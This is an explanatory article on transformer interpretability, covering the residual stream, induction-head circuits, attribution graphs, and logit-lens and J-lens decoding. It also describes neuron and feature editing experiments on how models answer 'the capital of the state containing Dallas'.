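# Circuits in the residual stream, and what happens when single neurons are edited

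## How a transformer's layers communicate, and what a circuit is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in that vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next place in the text. It computes these scores with a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer adds a vector, a long list of numbers, to a running sum called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum rather than directly from earlier layers.

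A circuit is a set of parts of the model that carry out one computation together by reading from the residual stream and adding to it. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. Researchers in the field also switch off neurons, add vectors to the stream or rewrite a few weights to see what the model then does. Every later layer can read what a neuron adds to the stream, so changing one neuron can alter several computations, including some the researcher did not mean to change. Some edits fail because the researcher does not understand the surrounding circuit, though others work well without that knowledge.

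The idea of circuits came from work on vision models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to studies from 2017 onwards that visualised what image networks respond to, and to a 2020 research programme that described such networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Language models needed a different description, mostly because of attention. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provided one, and the field still uses its vocabulary.

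### The residual stream

The stream holds one vector for each token position. Its length is hundreds of numbers in a small model and can reach the tens of thousands in a large one. At the bottom of the stack the vector is the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token during training. Then come the layers, in alternation. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Writing x for the stream at one position, the update rule is:

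x after attention = x + (the sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer)

x after the MLP = x + (the sum of the outputs of all neurons in the layer)

Nothing ever overwrites x. Unrolling the rule gives the stream at any depth as

x = embedding + everything that all earlier heads and neurons have written at this position.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

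Because the stream is a sum, a vector that an early layer writes stays in it until some later part writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues found that certain neurons write nearly the opposite of the direction they read, a hint that they erase information, which would clear space for other information. Layer 40 can also read what layer 3 wrote as easily as what layer 39 wrote. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights shows how strongly the two connect. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

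The stream is also crowded, because many neurons have to communicate through the same vector. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are about a hundred neurons below for every dimension, and another hundred above. Directions in the stream matter, but the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, without changing the model's behaviour (setting aside the normalisation step).

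### Normalisation

Before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales a copy of it, leaving the stream itself at its original size. In the classic version, layer normalisation, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Many newer models skip the subtraction.

Elhage and colleagues show that all of this except the division is a fixed linear operation that can be folded into the weights of the layer that reads. The divisor depends on everything in the stream at that position, so reading is linear except for one scaling factor per position and layer. An analyst can treat that factor as a constant for most purposes, but not for large edits, because adding a very long vector to the stream also shrinks everything else that later layers read at that position.

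### The anatomy of a neuron

A neuron computes a single number, multiplies a fixed writing vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. In older models the number is a = f(r·x), where r is the neuron's reading vector, r·x is its dot product with the normalised stream, and f lets positive values through and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. In the course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the reading vectors as pattern detectors. The better the stream matches the pattern, the more of its writing vector the neuron adds to the stream.

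Current models mostly use a gated form with two reading vectors, g and u:

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

output = a·w

SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. So g works as a gate, and u sets the amount and the sign. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 2, a is about 7.9. If u·x is −2, a is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes the stream equally hard in the opposite direction. If g·x is −4 and u·x is 2, the gate is nearly shut and a is about −0.14.

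The writing vector w is the same on every prompt, whatever switched the neuron on, and only the amount a varies. This makes a single neuron convenient to edit, since the editor can control a, but the effects are hard to confine because every later part whose reading vector overlaps with w will pick up the change.

### What a head attends to and what it moves

An attention head does two separable things. It selects earlier positions, and it moves something from them.

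For the selection, the head computes a query at the current position i, q = W_Q x_i, and a key at each position j up to and including i, k = W_K x_j. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one, and these are the head's attention pattern. For the moving, the head multiplies the stream at each position j by two further matrices and adds up the results in proportion to the pattern:

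output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into a QK circuit, which selects the positions to read from, and an OV circuit, which moves information from those positions. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of the head is linear.

The separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models in which a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends from the preposition back to "keep". The OV half's output depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" each time. This also makes the model more likely to write "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

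### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as the language being French, a bracket still being open, or the subject being a city in Texas. The representation is usually a direction in the residual stream or in the space of many neurons' activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This would explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, though there are rival explanations.

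A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. This definition leaves open which parts to use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, because both heads and neurons can respond to several kinds of thing. An analyst therefore has to choose how to divide the network, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. A circuit diagram is such a hypothesis. Two people who choose different parts can draw different diagrams of the same computation without either being wrong.

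### The smallest circuit: an induction pair

The standard example needs only two attention heads. Suppose a text begins with "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr Durs", and the vocabulary splits the name into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". The model should now output "ley", even if the name is rare or made up.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. At the first "ley", it writes something like "the token before this one was Durs" to the residual stream. The stream at that position then holds both the token itself and the token before it.

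The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Durs", it computes a query from the current token. Its weights make this query match keys containing "the token before this one was Durs". The first "ley" has such a key, so the head attends there. Its OV half then copies "ley" to the current position and raises the logit of "ley".

The algebra shows where the dependence lies. Write e(ley) for the embedding of "ley", and P for the matrix by which the previous-token head copies. Leaving other contributions aside, the stream at the first "ley" is e(ley) + P e(Durs). The attention score between the second "Durs" and this position is then the sum of two terms:

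(W_Q e(Durs)) · (W_K e(ley)) + (W_Q e(Durs)) · (W_K P e(Durs))

The score is large because of the right-hand term, which compares "Durs" with "Durs". The left-hand term is small because it compares "Durs" with "ley", which have nothing in common.

If we set the output of the previous-token head to zero, P e(Durs) vanishes, and so does the right-hand term. Suppose the induction head can attend to a hundred positions, and the match had put "ley" eight points above the rest. Softmax then gave "ley" about 97 per cent of the attention. Without the term, all scores are equal and "ley" gets 1 per cent. (In practice, Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head without a match attends to a special marker at the start of the text and does nothing.) The induction head no longer works, even though none of its weights have changed.

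Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the content that the later head moves. They tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Real models are somewhat more complicated than the minimal circuit. In a later correction to the paper, Chris Olah reported that two of the induction heads in the two-layer model also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

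### From two layers to large models

Elhage and colleagues first developed the framework on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called the missing MLPs a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the study of induction heads to larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They defined an induction head by its behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes the model more likely to predict it. They argued that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's growing accuracy as it reads further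 into a text. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

Researchers have since tested the circuit directly in bigger models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, searched seven model configurations for heads with the right attention patterns. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, Xu found a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4. When Xu set the previous-token heads to zero, accuracy at completing repeated random pairs fell to 0 per cent in Pythia 1B and in OLMo 1B, another open model. Switching off random heads had no such effect. But the intact models completed only 81 (4.05 per cent) and 20 (1.00 per cent) of 2,000 sequences correctly, respectively. The direction of the result is clear, but it would be more convincing on a task that the models could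 do.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides a better test of that kind, using Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google. The prompt contains sums that are off by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model continues the pattern. Ablating the previous-token heads almost completely returned the model to its default behaviour. The model evidently uses something like the Dursley circuit here, but copies a rule instead of a token.

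The later head matters as well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences that set the outputs of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had another way to work out part of the answer.

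The framework now covers much more than induction. Barez and colleagues list circuits for arithmetic and for working out which name completes a sentence, and they say researchers became able to extract features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders also made it feasible to analyze MLP layers.

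### Ways of intervening

Ablation switches a part off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is often safer, because setting the output to zero may leave the residual stream in a state that later layers never received in training.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another prompt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses it to find heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. The experimenters ran a model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, put one head's output from the clean run into the same position in the corrupted run, and measured whether the probability of a word's second token rose. A head that raises this probability one step early probably carries information about the whole word. Patching is a narrower test than ablation because the model itself produced the new value.

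Steering adds a chosen vector v to the stream while the model runs, so x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. Forcing a neuron's activation up is also steering, with the neuron's writing vector as v.

All of these last for one run, but a weight edit changes the model's parameters permanently. Setting a neuron's writing vector to zero and saving the model ablates that neuron on every future prompt. Changing its reading vectors instead alters when the neuron is active, but not what it does when active.

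### Direct and indirect effects

Any of these interventions can reach the output by two routes. As Loftus and colleagues point out, the final stream is a sum, so one can apply the unembedding to each term separately:

logits = W_U s (embedding + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_n)

Here o₁ to o_n are the outputs of all heads and neurons at the last position, and s is the final normalisation. The direct effect of a part is its own term, W_U s o. For a neuron this is easy to compute from the weights, because o is always a multiple of w. The indirect effect is the change in all the other terms, which occurs because later parts read a different stream and so write different outputs.

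The previous-token head affects the output almost entirely indirectly, through later heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, measured this in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each input showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. It did so 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the layer 1 heads from the final sum but kept layer 2's attention patterns and values as they were in an intact run, accuracy fell by 0.01 points. Layer 1 contributes almost nothing directly, but the induction heads in layer 2 rely on it to find the right label, so measuring only direct effects would miss half the circuit.

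Ablation can also mislead when heads duplicate one another's work. Layer 2 of this model had eight heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying on ablation alone. If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be idle, or other parts may be able to do its work.

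### Reading the stream: the logit lens and the J-lens

Since every layer adds to the same sum, one can stop halfway and decode what is there. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate stream vector h at layer ℓ:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method works well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model has not yet put its information into the form the output step needs.

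The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, corrects for that. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first maps the vector forward through the average effect of the later layers:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a square matrix that describes how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final stream at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions and a thousand ordinary prompts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

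The two formulas correspond to the two routes to the output. At a single position, the final stream equals h plus whatever the later layers write, so its derivative with respect to h is the identity plus a term for how those layers respond. The logit lens keeps only the identity, which is the direct effect. The J-lens also includes the responses, averaged over many contexts, and the effects on later positions. Because of the averaging, J_ℓ describes what a vector tends to do, which may differ from what it does on a particular prompt. The J-lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

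*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the J-lens, compares it with the logit lens on a small open model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue the prompt sensibly, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs. Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Under the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is only one prompt, but the J-lens was built for cases like it, where an intermediate step never appears in the output.

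A word can be decoded from the stream even if the model doesn't use it, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. The J-lens supplies the directions for this. Each vocabulary token t has a vector v_t, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. One can steer along v_t, or ablate the concept by removing the stream's component along v_t. To swap two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", one puts their vectors side by side in a matrix V and computes the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which works even when the vectors are not at right angles. One then exchanges the two entries of c to get c′, and replaces h with h + V(c′ − c). The part of the stream at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

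## Answering a two-step question about Dallas, Texas and Austin

Like the spider prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps to answer, and researchers have studied it much more closely. A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model could do the same within one pass through its layers, writing a representation of Texas to the residual stream on the way. It could also have memorised from its training text that Austin follows sentences like this one, without representing Texas at all. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it uses.

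In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model uses two routes, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Many of Haiku's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with units, or features, that are easier to label. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it takes in (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Its features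 therefore stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes to the output of one MLP layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the equations. Writing x_ℓ for the stream that layer ℓ reads at one position, the feature activations a_ℓ and the estimated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

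a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Each row of the matrix E_ℓ is one feature's reading vector. JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The columns of the D matrices are writing vectors, and a feature has a separate one for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature's activation grows, so one strongly active feature is penalised less than many weak ones, and the transcoder learns to use few at a time. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

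When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 per cent of prompts. (They had excluded prompts where the original model was right with more than 80 per cent confidence.) To study a single prompt, they therefore record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant, which they call an error node. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently, so any circuit found in it is a hypothesis about Haiku.

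### Drawing the attribution graph

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, everything that lies between one feature and the next is linear. The influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the writing vectors of s to the reading vector of t. Some paths stay at one position in the stream, and others pass through the OV half of an attention head to a later position. The input to t is the sum of A(s→t) over every s that comes before t.

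Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, and all other sources together contribute 1. The Texas feature then receives 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. If its threshold is 2, it is active. Without the Dallas feature, it would receive only 1 and be inactive.

An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens, and its edges are the values A(s→t). Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers label each feature by reading texts on which it is active, and group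 features that seem to have the same role.

### The route through Texas and the shortcut

In the Dallas graph, features for the word "Dallas" activate a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of Austin, directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. The Texas group supplies the state and the "say a capital" group supplies the kind of answer, so together they favor Austin.

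The labels simplify the features a good deal. One of the Texas features is active on text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with the question. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature in the late layers that lowers the logit of Austin just when Austin is the likely next word. They suspect that it regulates the model's confidence.

The shortcut consists of direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin, with no Texas feature in between. So the graph contains a two-step route and something closer to a memorised association, and both make the answer "Austin" more likely.

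To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues edited Haiku itself, setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation, a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

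The changes in the model's output are better evidence here than the changes in other features. The researchers held activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so indirect effects could appear only after it. This method partly guarantees that the graph and the experiment will agree about features before that layer, but it doesn't guarantee the model's final answer.

The most direct test replaces Texas with another state. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word Dallas, so if Haiku had relied mainly on the shortcut, the answer should have stayed Austin. They made similar swaps with places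 that are not U.S. states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less well into a circuit that was handling states.

The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer. It doesn't measure how much each of the two routes contributes on an ordinary run, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention.

### What the graph leaves out

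Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and the Dallas prompt is one of them. Even in these cases, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) addresses the second of these worries with a test on 100 questions about capitals, half with a U.S. state as the middle step and half with a country. An automatic labelling procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs, and people who checked the other three found such features in two of them. Setting the group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. The middle step is evidently common on questions of this form.

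An attribution graph also describes a single run of the model. In a joint report from several laboratories that rebuilt the method for open models, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare these graphs to execution traces, the logs a program leaves when it runs once. A graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores facts about cities in general. The report adds that error nodes often carry so much of the influence that the important circuit can't be traced.

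The largest gap is attention. The method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph includes the OV circuits but not the QK circuits and can't explain why a head attended to Dallas. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) fills in some of this for Gemma-2 2B, another open model, by tracing the signals that determine where heads attend. On the Dallas prompt, one chain of heads links "state" to "containing" and then "containing" to "Dallas". Another head links "capital" with the final "is". These heads work out what the question asks for, which the transcoder graph takes as given.

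### The same question in raw neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and leaves an error term. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found on a grammar test that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of learned features. They then traced the Dallas task through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

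Each neuron's score is its activation times the rate at which the summed logits of the five most likely answers change with that activation. One backward pass through a simplified copy of the model computes all the scores. The copy freezes attention patterns and normalisation, much as the transcoder method does, and also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron.

The last step needs a correction for gated neurons. In their formula, a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), the SiLU term is g·x times a factor between 0 and 1. If one freezes that factor and calls it k, the neuron becomes

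a = k (g·x)(u·x)

Since x appears twice, doubling x multiplies a by four, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2a instead of a. For the neuron with g·x = 4 and u·x = 2, whose activation is about 7.9, the method would assign a total credit of about 15.7. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at this point so that the credit adds up to the activation. Otherwise, every pass through an MLP layer would double the apparent importance of whatever came before it.

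On the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above the threshold, which was half a per cent of the summed logits. (The researchers had first excluded 12 neurons that were active everywhere.) From the 257 they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention |
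|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | no details listed |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | the word in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | the word in English and other languages; statehood |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 | the word "capital", in all four |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 | words ending in "un", for one of them |

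In this reduced circuit, the step from city to state depends on four neurons, two for Dallas and two for Texas. The match with Haiku is striking because the model and the units of analysis are both different. But it is partly due to selection, since people who knew the earlier study chose and sorted the 23 neurons. The labels are also approximate, as the description of one Dallas neuron is mainly about Houston.

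Steering gives firmer support. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and each change fit the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

They then rescaled the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, by factors from zero to two on all 50 questions. In most cases, rescaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model then gives the result of the first step and leaves out the second, which is hard to explain if it only recalls Austin from the wording of the question.

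Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, later replaced the hand-picking with a program that sorts neurons into 64 clusters according to which input words activate them and which answers they promote. A language model labels the clusters. They then set one cluster at a time to zero on the Dallas question. The intact model gave Austin a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became Texas, at 93.4 per cent. Without a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", Austin fell to 52.7 per cent and Oklahoma rose to 22.1 per cent, presumably as the first word of Oklahoma City, the capital of the neighbouring state. Removing a third cluster, which normally suppresses southern capitals, raised Austin to 98.4 per cent.

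Removing most clusters made little difference. Austin also remained the most likely answer after the "Dallas Texas" cluster was removed. The shortcut, or other neurons that carry the same information, could explain this. Haiku's output changed to other capitals when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Dallas features, but they pushed those features below zero, while this experiment only switched the neurons off.

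### Where the model holds "Texas"

The studies of features and neurons identify what takes part in the computation, but an editor also has to know at which token and layer to intervene. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer open model from Google. Their viewer lets the user decode and edit the stream at any layer and token. They used 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, where the middle step is a country. The model answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others correctly, and the experiments use only those. In most of its wrong answers, the model gave the middle step, such as "Florida" for the question about Tampa.

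In the U.S. questions, the J-lens places the state among the top five words at the city token from about layer 7. In the other questions, the country appears from about layer 15. Under the logit lens, they appear only at layers 22 and 24. The J-lens detects them earlier because "Texas" at the Dallas token matters for a later word, and the logit lens doesn't measure effects on later positions. As a control, the researchers looked for a wrong state, such as California on the Dallas question, and it never entered the top five at the city token under either lens.

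"Texas" can also be decoded at the last token of the prompt, "is", where the model produces its answer. On the Dallas question, "Texas" enters the J-lens's top five at this token at layer 23 and ranks first at layer 25. "Austin" follows at layer 26. The state came before the capital in 92 per cent of the U.S. questions, as expected if the model first finds the state and then its capital.

### The swap and its controls

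To find out whether the model uses these words, Zahedi and colleagues replaced them. Let h be the stream vector at one layer and token, o the old word and n the new one, and let d_o and d_n be the words' directions, each scaled to length one. The swap is

h′ = h − (h·d_o) d_o + s |h·d_o| d_n

The product h·d_o measures how much of the old word the vector contains. The second term removes that amount, and the third adds s times as much of the new word. If the vector at Dallas contains 5 units of Texas and s is 4, the edit removes the 5 units and adds 20 units of California. The directions are the J-lens vectors v_t from the previous section, rescaled. The formula is cruder than the coordinate exchange described there. It ignores how much of the new word was already present, and if the two directions overlap, adding the new word puts back some of the old one.

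At the Dallas token in layer 21, with s = 4, the swap changed the answer from Austin, at 92 per cent, to Sacramento, at 89 per cent. Over all pairs of questions, the success rates were:

| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
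| Random change of the same size | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The random edits rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. The researchers also used activation patching to set an upper bound, copying the entire stream vector at the city token from a run on the other city's question. The swap succeeded about as often as the copy, although it needs only the two words and no second run. Swapping the city's name worked less well than swapping its state, which suggests that by the middle layers, later parts of the model use the state at this token more than the name.

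The order in which words become decodable under a lens is weak evidence about the order in which the model computes them. In 77 per cent of the world questions, the capital became decodable at the last token no later than the country did. That would fit a memorised link from city to capital, but swapping the country at the city token redirected 98 per cent of the answers, which such a link wouldn't predict.

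### The handoff

The swap at the city token works only up to a certain layer. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token, so information at the Dallas token can affect the answer only if an attention head in a later layer copies it forward. Once the heads have copied "Texas", it is still in the stream at Dallas, but changing it there no longer affects the answer. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

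They located it by copying stream vectors from the Oakland question into the Dallas question, one layer at a time. Up to layer 24, copying the vector at the city token changed the answer, and copying the vector at the last token had no effect. From layer 25 on, the reverse was true. The information that determines the answer therefore moves from the city token to the last token at around layer 25.

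The layer where the handoff happens depends on the question. On one-step prompts, which list several countries with their capitals and then ask for one more, the handoff came earlier in the same model. When the researchers replaced the vector at "Russia" with one for Japan, the model answered "Tokyo" if the replacement was made at layer 21 or earlier, and "Moscow" if it was made at layer 22 or later. Someone who found the right layer to edit on one kind of prompt would have to check it again on another.

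*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,038 cities in 25 countries. Replacing the whole stream vector at the last token redirected at most 5 per cent of answers at layers up to 20, but all of them at layer 24, by which point the model had completed the second step.

### A word that is readable but not used

The last row of the table is surprising. From layer 23 on, "Texas" is as easy to decode at the last token as at Dallas, but swapping it there almost never produces the new state's capital. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer with the state's name, "California". The model apparently uses a word at the last token as a candidate for the next word, and no longer to look up a capital. Someone who had only the decoded words would see "Texas" in both places and couldn't tell that an edit works at Dallas but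 fails at the last token.

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city token. The failed swap alone doesn't establish this, because a swap changes the stream along only one direction, which the J-lens derives from an average over many contexts. That direction can miss information the stream contains. In their own experiments with prompts that ask for a word's opposite or its French translation, swapping the word failed in at least 93 per cent of cases, though copying the whole vector succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent. So the last token could still hold the state in a form the J-lens doesn't detect. The copying experiments don't rule this out either, since a vector copied after the handoff may already contain the capital. The failed swap does show that the "Texas" decoded at the last token is not what leads the model to Austin.

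The opposites also show that an edit can work at only a few layers. The correct answer to one prompt is "due", the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" gave "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the J-lens decodes both words as formatting marks, so there is no useful direction to swap, and by layer 21 later tokens have already read the word. This was the only one of 100 such pairs on which the swap succeeded. Replacing "comfortable" with "unfold" failed at every layer, because "comfortable" became decodable only after later tokens had read it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that words with many meanings suffer most from the averaging, while place names mean much the same thing in every context.

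The better lens depends on the purpose of the edit. Logit-lens directions worked better for pushing an answer straight to the output. Adding a word's logit-lens direction at the last token made the model output that word for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while J-lens directions reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. J-lens directions worked better for changing a fact that the rest of the circuit will use at later tokens. On questions about a country's capital, swaps at layer 20 succeeded in 73 per cent of pairs with J-lens directions, against 2 per cent with logit-lens directions. In the middle layers, the two directions for the same word are nearly at right angles.

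These results come from one modestly sized model, one prompt format per task, and single-token words. Zahedi and colleagues also tested questions that Gemma answers by writing out its reasoning. For 39 to 43 per cent of the two-fact questions it got right, depending on the lens, the final answer was already the top decoded word somewhere in the prompt, before the written reasoning began. For single-fact questions, the share was about 90 per cent. Only puzzles about putting objects in order showed no sign of an early answer. The researchers made no edits in this experiment, so they could not tell whether the model uses the early answer when it writes its reasoning, or whether it is another word that can be decoded but has no effect.

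## Which part of the residual stream carries deliberate reasoning

Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the Dallas token changes the stream along only two directions out of thousands, yet the model answers "Sacramento". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic argue that the concepts Claude can report and reason with make up a small part of what its stream holds. They call this part the J-space. Their claim would explain why such a small edit is enough to change the answer.

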